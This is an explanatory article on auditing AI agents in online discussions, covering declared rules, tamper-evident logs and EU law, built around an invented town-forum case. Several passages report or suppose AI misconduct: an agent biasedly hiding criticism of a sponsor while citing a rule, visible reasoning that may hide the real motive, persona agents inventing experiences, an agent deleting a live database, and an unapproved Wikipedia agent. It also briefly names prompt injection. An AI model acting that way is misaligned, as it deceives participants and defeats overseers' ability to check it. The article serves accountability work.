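# Independent auditing of AI agents' participation in online discussions

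## AI agents in online discussions and what an audit of them must establish

Independent auditing of AI agents in online discussions means checking from outside whether an agent kept to the role and rules that its operator declared for it. An AI agent here is a system that uses a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) to act through an account. Other people in the discussion mostly see the results of its actions, such as a new reply or a removed post. They can rarely find out what instructions the agent had, what else it did that day, or whether anyone has since altered the record. Such auditing has become a practical concern now that researchers at the University of Zurich have run undisclosed AI accounts in a Reddit debating forum and agents have their own social network, Moltbook, the subject of *When Agents Talk* (2026).

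### What the agents do

The simplest thing an agent can do in a discussion is post and reply. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, ran a four-day experiment with 221 students in nine discussion threads, some for humans only and some that included agents. In the human-only discussions, 63% of participants got no reply. The share fell to 27% with generic agents and to 21% with agents given personas, which wrote as a particular kind of person. The students' own contributions were also broader when agents took part. These are decent reasons to want agents in a discussion. But while the generic agents asked more questions, those with personas more often shared personal experiences, which a language model presumably does not have. Whether that is a harmless way to get people talking or a deception depends on what the operator told the participants and which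 rules it set, and nobody can tell either from the post itself.

Other systems facilitate discussions instead. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which manages the speaking queue and agenda for small video discussions, ideally of 8 to 15 people, without a human moderator in the room. More than 30,000 people deliberated on it between 2018 and 2025. The platform also nudges quiet participants to speak and can suggest to them the arguments that the group has discussed least so far. The rest of the group does not see these nudges, so a record of the public conversation alone would omit part of what the facilitator did.

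Agents can also summarise discussions. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, noted that reading one large online consultation thoroughly typically takes dozens of hours, which explains the appeal of using a language model instead. Delegating this work also gives the model some power, since a busy official may read only the summary.

The remaining activities are moderation actions, which are decisions that change how a post or account is shown or treated, such as labeling a post, hiding it, or banning an account. Reddit's Rules Hub is a current example. Horne (2026) explains in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* that the older Automod tool looks for particular words or patterns, while Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a community's rule. The community's volunteer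 moderators write the rules and choose how the system handles violations. They can have it send the post to a queue for human review or remove the post without human review. Reddit tested the tool with moderators from more than 700 communities and says it is not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

Language models took over roughly half of Meta's human moderation requests in 2025, and the company plans to raise that share above 90 percent for some types of content, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that the company's AI has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users can often appeal only through more AI.

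### Who is involved

An AI agent's operator configures and runs it, and the model provider supplies its language model. The platform is the site where the discussion takes place, the participants are the people who write there, and the auditor is whoever checks the agent's conduct afterwards.

One organisation can hold more than one of these positions, and the arrangement can change without any visible sign. Meta is both platform and operator for its moderation systems. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that those systems used Google's Gemini model until Meta told employees to switch to its own Muse Spark, which made Meta the model provider too. On Reddit, the operator's position is split between volunteers, who decide which rules the agent enforces and how severely, and the company, which runs the software. If a removal is wrong,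 the fault could lie in the volunteers' wording, Reddit's software or the model, and an auditor would need evidence about all three.

### Logs, company reports and audits

Three kinds of document get described as transparency, and they support very different conclusions.

A log records an agent's actions in order, with one entry for each. Rules Hub keeps a log, and Social Media Today's *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (2026) quotes Reddit's promise that moderators can "review logs and insights" on how their rules perform. This is useful to a moderator who trusts the system and wants to tune it, but it is weaker evidence for a member who suspects the moderators. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) write in *Agent Flight Recorder* that the tools companies now use to monitor their agents help a cooperative operator find faults, but assume that a single party both writes and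 reads the log and that the log can be altered. Both assumptions are a problem in a dispute with the operator.

A transparency report is a company's own account of how its systems perform. When Meta (2026) announced that it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI, it promised greater accuracy, and it has since published figures. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says that Meta's system for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In November 2026, the company reported that its systems made an average of 13% fewer mistakes than humans across its tests. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees had meanwhile told the *Guardian* that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should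 leave alone.

Both accounts could be true, because an average can improve while errors pile up in a few languages. To check, an outsider would need the posts that Meta tested, the decision on each and the standard by which Meta counted a mistake. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, expected significant benefits "if its proposals live up to their goals".

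An independent audit is carried out by a party that does not depend on the audited company for its verdict. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) defines AI auditing as evaluation from an outside perspective, ideally by independent third parties and with accountability as a goal. An auditor may use the company's log and transparency report, but treats them as evidence to test.

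### An invented example: the planning forum

The following case is invented. A town council opens an online forum about the future of a disused bus depot. The council operates an AI agent that facilitates the discussion. A software company owns the platform, and another company provides the language model. A local builder, Calder Homes, sponsors the forum and wants to build on the site.

The council has published the agent's role. The agent may post summaries. It may hide a post that gives a private person's address or phone number (rule 1), insults or threatens another participant (rule 2), or is advertising (rule 3). It may ban an account only after a council officer approves. On one Tuesday it takes eight actions.

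| No. | Time | Action | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:00 | Posts a summary of Monday's discussion | Role |
| 2 | 09:12 | Hides a post with a resident's phone number | Rule 1 |
| 3 | 10:40 | Hides an advertisement for loft conversions | Rule 3 |
| 4 | 12:00 | Posts a midday summary | Role |
| 5 | 13:26 | Hides a post that criticises Calder Homes | Rule 2 |
| 6 | 15:05 | Hides a post that calls another resident an idiot | Rule 2 |
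| 7 | 16:30 | Bans the account behind the advertisement | Officer's approval at 16:22 |
| 8 | 18:00 | Posts an evening summary | Role |

The fifth post read, "Calder Homes pays for this forum. Guess who gets the depot." Its writer notices that the post is gone and suspects that the sponsor was involved. The council replies that the agent simply followed its rules. An auditor who arrives a month later doesn't have the table above and has to work out whether the council is right.

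### The six conditions

The council's claim is that on Tuesday the agent kept to its declared role and rules. An audit that supports this claim has to establish six things:

1. The operator stated the role and rules in advance.
2. The record holds what is needed to test them.
3. Nobody has changed the record.
4. The record is complete, and it comes from the system that the operator declared.
5. The auditor judged the conduct against the rules by a method that others can repeat.
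6. The auditor is independent and has access to the evidence.

If any one of these fails, the claim is unproved, though it may still be true. For example, the agent may have behaved perfectly while the council kept a useless log. Strength in one does not make up for weakness in another, as the fifth action shows.

The auditor must first establish which rules applied when the post was hidden. Suppose rule 2 originally covered only threats, and the council added insults on Wednesday, after the complaint. The hidden post might fit the rule the auditor finds on the website, but that would not show what the rule covered on Tuesday afternoon. The auditor therefore needs a declaration, which is a public statement of the agent's operator, role, powers and rules, and it must carry a date that the council could not have invented later.

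The record must also contain enough detail for the auditor to judge each action. An entry that reads "13:26, post hidden" is accurate but nearly useless, because the auditor can see neither the post nor the rule that the agent applied. For the ban at 16:30, the auditor also has to know who approved it and when, since an approval at 16:45 would have come too late. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore build their log so that each entry links the action to the rule check that preceded it and to any human approval.

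The third condition is needed because the council holds the log and has a motive to alter it in its own favor. Someone could add an insult to the stored text of the fifth post, or delete the entry. Two standard techniques make such changes detectable.

The first is a hash, a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from data. SHA-256, the formula Bindschaedler and colleagues use, turns "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same hash as a given one. An auditor who received the hash of Tuesday's log on Tuesday evening can recompute it from the log a month later, and a mismatch means that the log has changed. The comparison proves little if only the council kept the hash, because the council could have replaced both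 the log and the hash.

The second device, a digital signature, ties a record to the holder of a secret key. In a toy version, the council keeps the number 7 secret and publishes the numbers 3 and 33. To sign the message 4, it raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. Anyone can check this signature with the public numbers by raising 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. If someone changes the message to 5, the check still gives 4, so the change is detected. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long so that outsiders cannot work out the secret one, and in practice the council would sign the hash of an entry. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key vouched for the record, but the record may still be false, since the council can sign a false entry.

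Neither device helps with an action that never reached the log. If the fifth action is missing from a log of seven intact, signed entries, every check on those seven will still succeed. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness, the property that every action is in the log, as a non-goal of their design, and an action that bypasses their recorder leaves no trace in the log.

The other half of the fourth condition concerns where the log entries came from. The log could look the same if a council employee had logged in to the agent's account and hidden the post by hand. It could also look the same if the council had swapped the language model on Monday night, much as Meta replaced Gemini, so that the declaration described a system no longer running.

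Even with a sound record, the auditor still has to decide whether the fifth post broke rule 2. The rule forbids insults to "another participant", and Calder Homes is a company and a sponsor. One auditor might say that the rule does not protect it, and another that the post insults the Calder employees who take part in the forum. A bare verdict of "compliant" would not show which reading the auditor chose. If the auditor publishes that reading and the steps that led to the verdict, someone else can repeat the work and identify exactly where they disagree. An audit is harder to repeat when an agent enforces the intent of a rule, as in Rules Hub, than when it matches a list of words, but auditors can still be systematic. For their study of which topics language models refuse to write about, Dai and colleagues collected material on 421 social issues, ran the same queries every two weeks and published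 the dataset and the code. They detected changes that no company had announced, such as a substantial rise in August 2025 in GPT-4.1's refusals of content related to Israel.

That study also shows why it is hard for an auditor to have both independence and access. Dai and colleagues could test the models without any special access, which protected their independence, but such a test cannot show what one agent did in one thread. For that the auditor needs the log, which belongs to the council. Publishing the hashes does not solve this. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a public hash proves that a record exists without making its contents available, so the parties need a separate agreement on who may see what. The audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms are one attempt to settle such terms by law. In the planning forum, an auditor whom Calder Homes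 chose and paid might have plenty of access, but the writer of the fifth post would have no reason to believe the auditor's verdict.

The conditions are this demanding because the council is claiming compliance, which is harder to prove than a breach. With a dated rule and one authentic entry showing that the ban came before the officer's approval, the auditor could conclude that the agent broke its rules, even if other entries were missing from the log. To clear the agent, the auditor has to account for all eight actions and be sure that the agent took no others.

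## Declared roles and rules

An auditor can check an agent only against something its operator committed to beforehand. The town council in the invented planning forum had published a role and three rules. That is a fair start, but it leaves out which account the agent uses, who at the council answers for it and whether anyone reads its summaries before they appear. A declaration that an outsider can test has eight parts:

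| Part | Planning forum | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The town council, with a named officer as contact | Someone has to answer for a breach |
| Account | One named account and no others | Separates the agent's actions from those of staff |
| Model | Name, version and supplier of the language model | A new model may apply the same rules differently |
| Role | Summarises and moderates the discussion | Gives the purpose of the agent's actions |
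| Powers | Posts summaries, hides posts, bans accounts, nothing else | Makes any other action a breach |
| Rules | Rules 1 to 3, and no ban without approval | Supplies the standard for each action |
| Human involvement | An officer approves each ban, and nobody reviews other actions first | Shows whose decision each action was |
| Version and date | Version 1, in force from 08:00 on Monday | Fixes which rules applied when |

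Without the words "nothing else", the agent could also send participants private messages, much as the Stanford platform nudges quiet speakers, and the auditor could not call that a breach.

Most of the difficulty is in the rules. A rule is testable if someone can describe in advance what evidence would show that the agent broke it. A single hidden post with no address in it would show that the agent broke the rule "hides only posts that contain a home address". It is hard to think of such evidence for "keeps the discussion constructive", because the council could defend almost every removal as constructive and a critic could attack the same removal as unconstructive.

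Small differences in wording also change what the auditor has to examine. An auditor can check that the agent hides *only* posts with a home address by reading the hidden posts, though an agent that never hid anything would also satisfy this rule. Checking that it hides *every* such post requires searching everything the agent left up. The term "home address" is itself imprecise, since "the blue house opposite the depot" identifies a home without giving an address. Some rules are easier to test than others, and a few worked examples in the declaration can remove much of the doubt.

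Some rules that communities care about, such as those on tone or good faith, will never be precise. One option is to declare a maximum error rate. A local council whose agent hides insulting posts could promise that a panel of residents would have kept no more than 5 of every 100 posts it hides. Similarly, Wikipedia's bot policy allows a bot to revert vandalism unsupervised if the community has accepted its rate of false positives.

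### What the EU's AI Act requires

In the EU, the closest thing to a legal duty to declare an agent is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It sets separate duties for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If the system interacts directly with people, the provider must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI. A deployer, roughly equivalent to the operator, uses the system under its own authority. It must label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

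If the council commissioned its agent and runs it under the council's name, the council is both provider and deployer. It would have to make the agent identify itself as an AI and probably label the summaries too. The company that only hosts the forum has neither duty, and Article 50 does not explicitly apply to the language model on its own.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, apply Article 50 of the EU AI Act to agents, including bots on social networks. The guidelines are not binding, but fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission reads the article as requiring an agent to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will interact with people must have it disclose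 that it is artificial wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. One prominent notice before a person's first interaction is usually enough, but the agent must also disclose that it is artificial when anyone asks. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague label such as "assistant". The law firm Ropes & Gray lists "agent" as another inadequate label.

People need not be told that they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission reads this exception narrowly. The provider must consider everyone likely to meet the agent, including children and older people if it is open to the public, and may rely on the exception only if an average member of that audience would have "almost no doubt left" that the agent is an AI. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough.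 A code assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a chatbot on an online platform does not if people may take its replies for a human's. An agent in an open forum would therefore nearly always have to identify itself as an AI.

The AI Act's disclosure rules have gaps. The Commission says the duty to inform does not cover spam filters because they do not hold an exchange with anyone. An agent that silently hides posts seems similar, so the writer of a hidden post may have no right under Article 50 to learn that an AI hid it. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires hosting services to give reasons when they restrict a post. The AI Act also excludes systems that researchers develop and put into service solely for scientific research, although research ethics and data protection law still apply. Undisclosed accounts like those in the Zurich experiment might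 therefore escape the labelling duty.

Suppose the council complies fully and every post by its agent carries the line "AI system, acting for the town council". The line helps residents decide how far to trust a summary and where to complain. But it would be true whether the agent hid only phone numbers or every criticism of Calder Homes. It states no rule the agent could break, so an auditor cannot use it to judge the agent's conduct. The Commission mentions as an example, but does not require, electronic credentials that could verify an agent's identity and authorisations, which would come closer to declaring its powers.

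The Act also requires logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or biometric identification. An agent is not high-risk simply because it talks to the public. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people to spot risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article specifies the minimum contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match.

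The EU has also postponed these requirements, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, according to the law firm Houthoff's summary, *AI Act* (2026). The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that technical standards and national frameworks were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Even once the requirements apply, the logs may not give auditors enough information. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. An operator has to define these in a declaration before a log can show whether anyone respected them.

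### How Wikipedia approves bots

Bots have edited Wikipedia since 2002, and its volunteers have developed a practice that comes close to a full declaration. As of May 2024, the English Wikipedia's bot policy requires an operator to get approval for each task and state precisely what the bot will do. The bot has its own account, usually with "Bot" at the end of the name. Its user page identifies the operator and describes the bot's tasks, whether a person assists, and how often and how fast it runs.

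Members of Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group, whom the community approves to oversee bots, typically order a short trial of a proposed bot and watch the results. Other editors can comment. Wikipedia archives the closed requests, so readers can later compare a bot's edits with what its operator asked permission to do. Small fixes to a bot rarely cause trouble, but a completely new task usually needs a new request. The community may block a bot that goes outside its approved task.

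This works because most bots do narrow jobs and their operators come forward. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist met neither condition. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, it ran on Anthropic's Claude model and had created several articles before volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated. It then added a notice to its user page that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for accuracy. The notice was honest but named no operator whom anyone could hold to account. The agent later volunteered a name, but editors were unsure whether it was correct and whether Wikipedia's privacy rules allowed them to discuss it. Gizmodo, citing the agent's blog, reports that the agent had not applied for approval and that it was instructed to edit Wikipedia but chose the articles itself.

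Wikipedia editors disagreed about whether the existing rules covered such an agent. Some thought the rule against "bot-like editing" was enough. Others pointed out that rules designed around speed and volume don't catch an agent that edits at a human pace. The policy's definition supports the first group, since it depends on whether a person still makes the decisions. But the policy would have been awkward to apply, because "edit Wikipedia" is not a precise task. The operator of an agent with that much freedom can't list its tasks in advance and has to declare limits on its powers instead, for example that it may write only on talk pages.

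Wikipedia's editors have since addressed part of the problem by restricting AI-generated content. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports a new guideline that bars text generated by language models from new and existing articles. Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own.

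### When the rules are a prompt

Wikipedia's reviewers can ask what a conventional bot's code does. When a bot uses a language model, its prompt, an instruction written in ordinary language, determines much of what it does. To moderate a forum, the operator writes a policy into the prompt, the software sends the prompt to the model with each new post, and the model returns a decision. The operator can change the policy by editing a sentence, without retraining the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way and also returns an explanation for each decision.

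The agent's prompt may differ from the rules that participants read. Suppose the council's public rule 2 covers insults to "another participant", but its prompt reads "hide insults to participants or to organisations that support the forum". The agent would then have followed its prompt when it hid the post about Calder Homes. The council's reply that the agent "simply followed its rules" would be true only if "its rules" meant the prompt rather than the public rules.

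Other instructions also rank above the council's. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes "prompt stacks", in which a model ranks instructions by who gave them. The model's developer comes first, then the businesses that build on the model, then the people who use it. The model is supposed to follow a moderation rule only where it is compatible with the instructions above it. If the developer had told the model to treat accusations against named companies as harmful, the council's agent might hide the same post even if the council's prompt were flawless, and the council might never learn why.

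Neumann and colleagues conclude that a prompt alone cannot govern moderation. The technical reasons, besides the ranking, are that models can misread language and that users can plant instructions in their posts that override the operator's (prompt injection). The other reason is that volunteers who moderate by hand discuss hard cases and revise their rules as they learn, and they lose that practice if a model takes over. They may also start rewording the rules to suit the model. Neumann and colleagues recommend testing how changes to a prompt affect decisions, giving communities a way to appeal, and using models only to assist human decisions.

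The paper is a short conceptual argument that relies on earlier studies for its technical claims, and it does not measure how often prompted moderators depart from their instructions. Human moderators also depart from written rules, and nobody can read their reasons afterwards, whereas a prompt at least exists as a text. But an auditor can use that text only if the operator discloses it, and it shows what the operator asked for, which may not be what the agent did. Auditors should therefore judge the agent against the public rules, though the prompt can help explain why the agent broke them.

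### Committing to a hidden prompt

The obvious remedy is to publish the prompt along with the rules. Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators may refuse because they worry about "easier circumvention". That worry is reasonable. If the council prompts its agent to treat any post with three or more links as advertising, an advertiser who reads the prompt will use two. Someone who knows the exact wording can also design a prompt injection around it. But secrecy is equally useful to a council that wants to protect its sponsor.

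A hash partly solves the problem of auditing a secret prompt. Before the agent starts work, the council publishes a hash of the agent's prompt in the dated declaration, and an outside party keeps a copy of the declaration. The council keeps the prompt secret but shows it to the auditor if a dispute arises. A matching hash then confirms that the council had this text on the date of the declaration.

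A bare hash can leak a short or predictable prompt, because an outsider could hash a thousand likely versions of the council's prompt and see whether one matches. The council should put a random string in front of the prompt before hashing and keep the string for the auditor. If the string has 32 random hexadecimal characters, an outsider would have 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible strings to try for each guess at the wording.

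Wikipedia's bot policy is a precedent for the disclosure part of this arrangement. The operator of a bot with administrator powers may keep its code private, but must show it to any administrator or member of the approvals group who asks. A published hash would add evidence that the code shown is the same code that existed when the hash was published.

The council could still cheat by publishing the hashes of two prompts, one fair and one biased, and later revealing only the fair one. The declaration must therefore tie exactly one hash to each version of the rules and each period. It should also promise that the prompt only explains how to recognise violations and never adds new grounds for hiding a post, which the auditor can check by reading the prompt. The council cannot commit to a model provider's instructions that it has never seen, so the provider would have to publish its own hash.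 A matching hash also does not prove that the agent ran on that prompt.

### Edited drafts, personas and changing rules

If an officer rewrites half of the agent's midday summary before it goes out, the European Commission does not require an AI label, provided that the officer examined the summary's substance, including the facts, and someone holds editorial responsibility. A spelling check would not be enough, and the exemption lapses if the agent makes substantive changes after the officer has signed off. A missing label does not show an auditor who decided what to include, so the declaration should describe human involvement separately for each kind of action. It might say that an officer can edit any summary, and that the agent posts its own draft if no officer responds within an hour. The auditor would then need both the draft and the final text. Approval can also be nominal, as when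 an officer clears 40 drafts in five minutes, an average of 7.5 seconds each.

Personas are harder to audit. Suppose the council gives its agent the character of a retired bus driver, and the agent writes, "I drove the 42 for thirty years." An operator might want such a persona because, in the student discussions that Chakraborty and colleagues studied, agents with personas left fewer participants without a reply. Even if the account is clearly labelled as AI, the Commission's guidelines require the agent to disclose its nature again if a reader is likely to be confused about it, and this claim could well confuse someone. The declaration determines whether the agent may invent a past. If it includes the persona, the post is within the role. If it also forbids false statements, the operator has made two incompatible promises, and the auditor should report the contradiction instead of choosing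 which to enforce. A rule such as "Never claims personal experience" is much easier to test, although it excludes most of what makes such a persona persuasive.

Rules can also change halfway through a discussion, as the Zurich researchers' method did during their experiment. Suppose the council adds insults to rule 2 at 09:00 on Wednesday, and at 09:30 the agent hides an insult that a resident posted on Tuesday. Hiding the post is defensible because the new rule was in force by then, but so is leaving it up, because the resident wrote it under the old rule. The declaration therefore has to specify whether a new rule applies to existing posts, as well as its version number and starting time. It is fairer not to apply new rules to existing posts by default, perhaps with an exception for urgent risks such as a published home address.

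Operators don't always announce changes, or even know about them. An editor who examined the public code behind TomWikiAssist found evidence that its operator had altered it after someone stopped the agent with a special string of characters and before a second attempt failed. A model provider can also change a model without changing its name, which is one possible explanation for the unannounced shifts in refusals that Dai and colleagues detected. The council can declare which model it believes it is using, but it needs the provider's cooperation to promise that the model will stay the same.

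## What a log entry should record

After an operator declares the rules, the auditor needs a log to compare with them. Bindschaedler and colleagues divide each entry in their Agent Flight Recorder into eight fields, which follow an action from the model's proposal to the result. They designed the recorder for agents that run commands and change databases, partly in response to a case in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database. The last column of this table adapts their fields to online discussions and is not part of their design.

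| Field | In the Agent Flight Recorder | In a discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool the model proposed to use, and its settings | The draft post, or the proposed moderation action and its target |
| Policy evaluation | Automatic checks on the proposal, their verdicts and the policy version | The rule applied, its version and the verdict |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and the request they saw | The same |
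| Execution | The exact command that ran | The text as sent, or the exact moderation command |
| Effects | What changed, or the error | What appeared or disappeared, and for whom |
| Context provenance | Documents and earlier results that the agent used | Posts, complaints and instructions that the agent had read |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and tools | The same, plus the model version and a hash of the prompt |
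| Delegation | Which agent asked for the action, and with what authority | Which agent or person asked for it |

A log entry should record intent, execution and effects separately because they can differ. If an officer rewrites an agent's summary, the intent field holds the agent's draft and the execution field holds the text submitted to the forum. If the forum then rejects the post because of a software fault, only the effects field shows that nobody saw it.

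The effects field should record what actually changed, and the forum's own software is a better source for this than the agent's account. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that users, agents and outside services each keep their own linked records, because an agent's record of itself is not enough to convince a third party. The field also has to show who could see the change, since a private message encouraging one quiet participant to speak is a different act from a public post with the same words.

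Context can decide whether a post breaks a rule. "Thanks, genius" is friendly after a helpful answer and probably an insult after a mistake, so the auditor has to know whether the agent read the previous post. The log entry should also record any complaints about the post. If a Calder Homes employee had reported the fifth post, its writer's suspicion would look much more reasonable.

The approval field includes the request that the approver saw, because an officer who saw the loft advertisement before approving the ban made a more informed decision than one who saw only "Ban this spammer?" Bindschaedler and colleagues add that the field should carry a signature or token that ties the approver to that specific action. Otherwise, anyone who can write to the log could type in an officer's name.

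Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs and looked for the check that had evaluated a destructive command. A text search returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the policy field returned only that entry. The comparison favors their system because they wrote the queries and tested it against a plain log rather than a mature audit tool. But a text search would have the same problem in a moderation log where every entry contains the word "rule".

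### Two complete entries

On the Tuesday in the planning forum, the agent's midday summary and its hiding of the fifth post might produce these entries:

| Field | Midday summary (action 4) | Hidden post (action 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Time and account | Tuesday 12:00, the agent's declared account | Tuesday 13:26, the same account |
| Intent | Post a summary of the morning's discussion | Hide post 212 |
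| Policy evaluation | Within the role, declaration version 1 | Post breaks rule 2 (insults), declaration version 1 |
| Human approval | Not required and none given; the agent decided alone | Not required and none given; the agent decided alone |
| Execution | Publish command with the full text | Hide command for post 212 |
| Effects | Forum published the text as post 207, visible to everyone | Forum hid post 212 from all participants; its writer got no notice |
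| Context provenance | Numbers and hashes of the 38 posts it summarised | Number and hash of post 212 and of the post it answered; no complaints |
| Code provenance | Model and software versions, hash of the prompt | Model and software versions, hash of the prompt |
| Delegation | None; the council's timetable triggered it | None |
| Appeal | None | Outcome goes in a later, linked entry |

The entry needs the hash as well as the number 212 because the writer could edit the post after the agent judged it. The auditor can use the hash to check whether a text matches the exact words the agent judged. If the council deletes the text, the writer can supply a copy for this check, but if nobody has a copy, the text cannot be recovered from the hash.

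The writer can appeal only after the agent has hidden the post, and nobody should edit a finished entry, so an appeal needs its own entry. This entry should link to the original and record the time, the officer who decided, the rule version they applied and whether they restored the post. Ozone, the moderation tool of the social network Bluesky, similarly has separate events for taking a post down, resolving an appeal and reversing the takedown. Its data format, reproduced in pub.dev's *toolsOzoneModerationDefs top-level constant*, lets a takedown cite up to five policies by name but has no separate field for their versions.

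### Posts that the agent left alone

Suppose the council logs only removals, and every removal is correct. In one month, the agent hides 36 insulting posts by opponents of Calder Homes's plan and 4 by supporters. Whether this is biased depends on how many insults each side wrote:

| | Opponents' insults | Hidden | Supporters' insults | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed agent | 45 | 36 (80%) | 5 | 4 (80%) |
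| Biased agent | 45 | 36 (80%) | 40 | 4 (10%) |

The two agents would leave identical logs of removals, even though the biased agent left 36 insults by supporters in place and the even-handed agent left one.

Those 36 posts are still visible on the forum, but writers edit and delete their posts, and an auditor can't tell from a visible post whether the agent judged it acceptable or never examined it. That matters because the council could protect the supporters by not sending their posts to the agent. The log should therefore contain an entry for every post the agent examined, including those it left alone. These entries can be short, with the post's number and hash, the time, the versions of the rules, model and prompt, and the verdict. The auditor still has to read a sample of the posts and judge them independently, because the agent would have marked all 36 insults as "no violation".

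Public moderation records mostly lack entries for posts that were examined and left alone. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms submit statements to the public DSA Transparency Database explaining why they restricted content. The format in the database's *API and Schema* usefully includes whether software detected the content and whether the decision was automated. But each submission must name at least one restriction, so a platform cannot enter a post that it left alone.

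Ozone does better because it lets moderators record a review without changing the post. They can "acknowledge" a report, which marks it as complete, according to *Ozone (Bluesky) Moderation*, a guide by IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators. But an acknowledgement answers a report, so it would not cover posts that an agent scanned on its own initiative.

The extra entries would take up little storage. In *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format, Sharif (2026) estimates that 10,000 entries a day take up 10 to 20 megabytes, or at most 7.2 gigabytes a year, not counting the text of the posts. Privacy is a bigger concern than storage because the log would cover everyone who posts, including people who break no rules.

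### The model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude this reasoning from their log because its form varies between model providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and providers' contracts may forbid customers from logging it.

Those are good practical reasons, but the exclusion deprives the auditor of evidence of why the agent acted. Suppose the model reasoned that post 212 would embarrass the sponsor and then cited rule 2. The eight fields would be the same as if the model had sincerely judged the post to be an insult. The auditor could still run the same model with the same prompt on a copy of the post that names a different company, and see whether the agent hides it. That would be evidence of how the agent tends to behave, but not of its reasoning at 13:26.

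Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, make the opposite choice and include the reasoning, so that an auditor can look for inconsistencies between it and the agent's actions. They also warn that the visible reasoning may differ from the reasoning that actually produced an action. So although a line about protecting the sponsor would count heavily against the council, the absence of such a line would not clear the agent. Sharif's format has an optional field for a hash of the reasoning, which would let an auditor verify the text later if someone has kept it. The council should probably keep the text wherever its contract allows, because it would help an auditor most when the agent had broken its rules.

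### Two draft formats

There is no adopted standard for these logs. According to slides for its 125th meeting, the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, had none for agent records that work across vendors. Proposals include Sharif's Agent Audit Trail (version 01, August 2026) and Stone's *AIVS* (version 01, September 2026). Both are individuals' internet drafts, which expire after six months unless renewed. The IETF has adopted neither, despite the word "Standard" in AIVS's full name. Stone also co-chairs W3C's *Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group*, which treats AIVS as a starting point for discussion.

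| Field | Agent Audit Trail | AIVS |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Type of action or decision | Type of action |
| Policy evaluation | Optional policy reference, and reasons if a check blocked the agent | None |
| Human approval | Referrals to a person, and optional details of any human override | None |
| Execution | Tool name and a hash of its settings | Tool name and readable inputs |
| Effects | Outcome and an optional hash of the output | Output, possibly shortened, and any error |
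| Context provenance | Optional hash of the input | None |
| Code provenance | Agent version and optional model name | Optional name of the software that produced the log |
| Delegation | Which agent received a task, and a hash of the task | None |
| Declared role | None | None |
| Community rule and version | No separate field, but fits in the policy reference | None |
| Appeal | None | None |

Neither proposal was designed for online discussions. Sharif's worked example is an agent that transfers £500, and the format has fields for sanctions checks and costs. Hiding post 212 would be logged as a "decision" with the outcome "success". The outcome "denied" means a check blocked something the agent tried to do, so an auditor who searched for "denied" would find none of the hidden posts. Sharif also bars raw text from the entries, so the council would have to store the posts separately.

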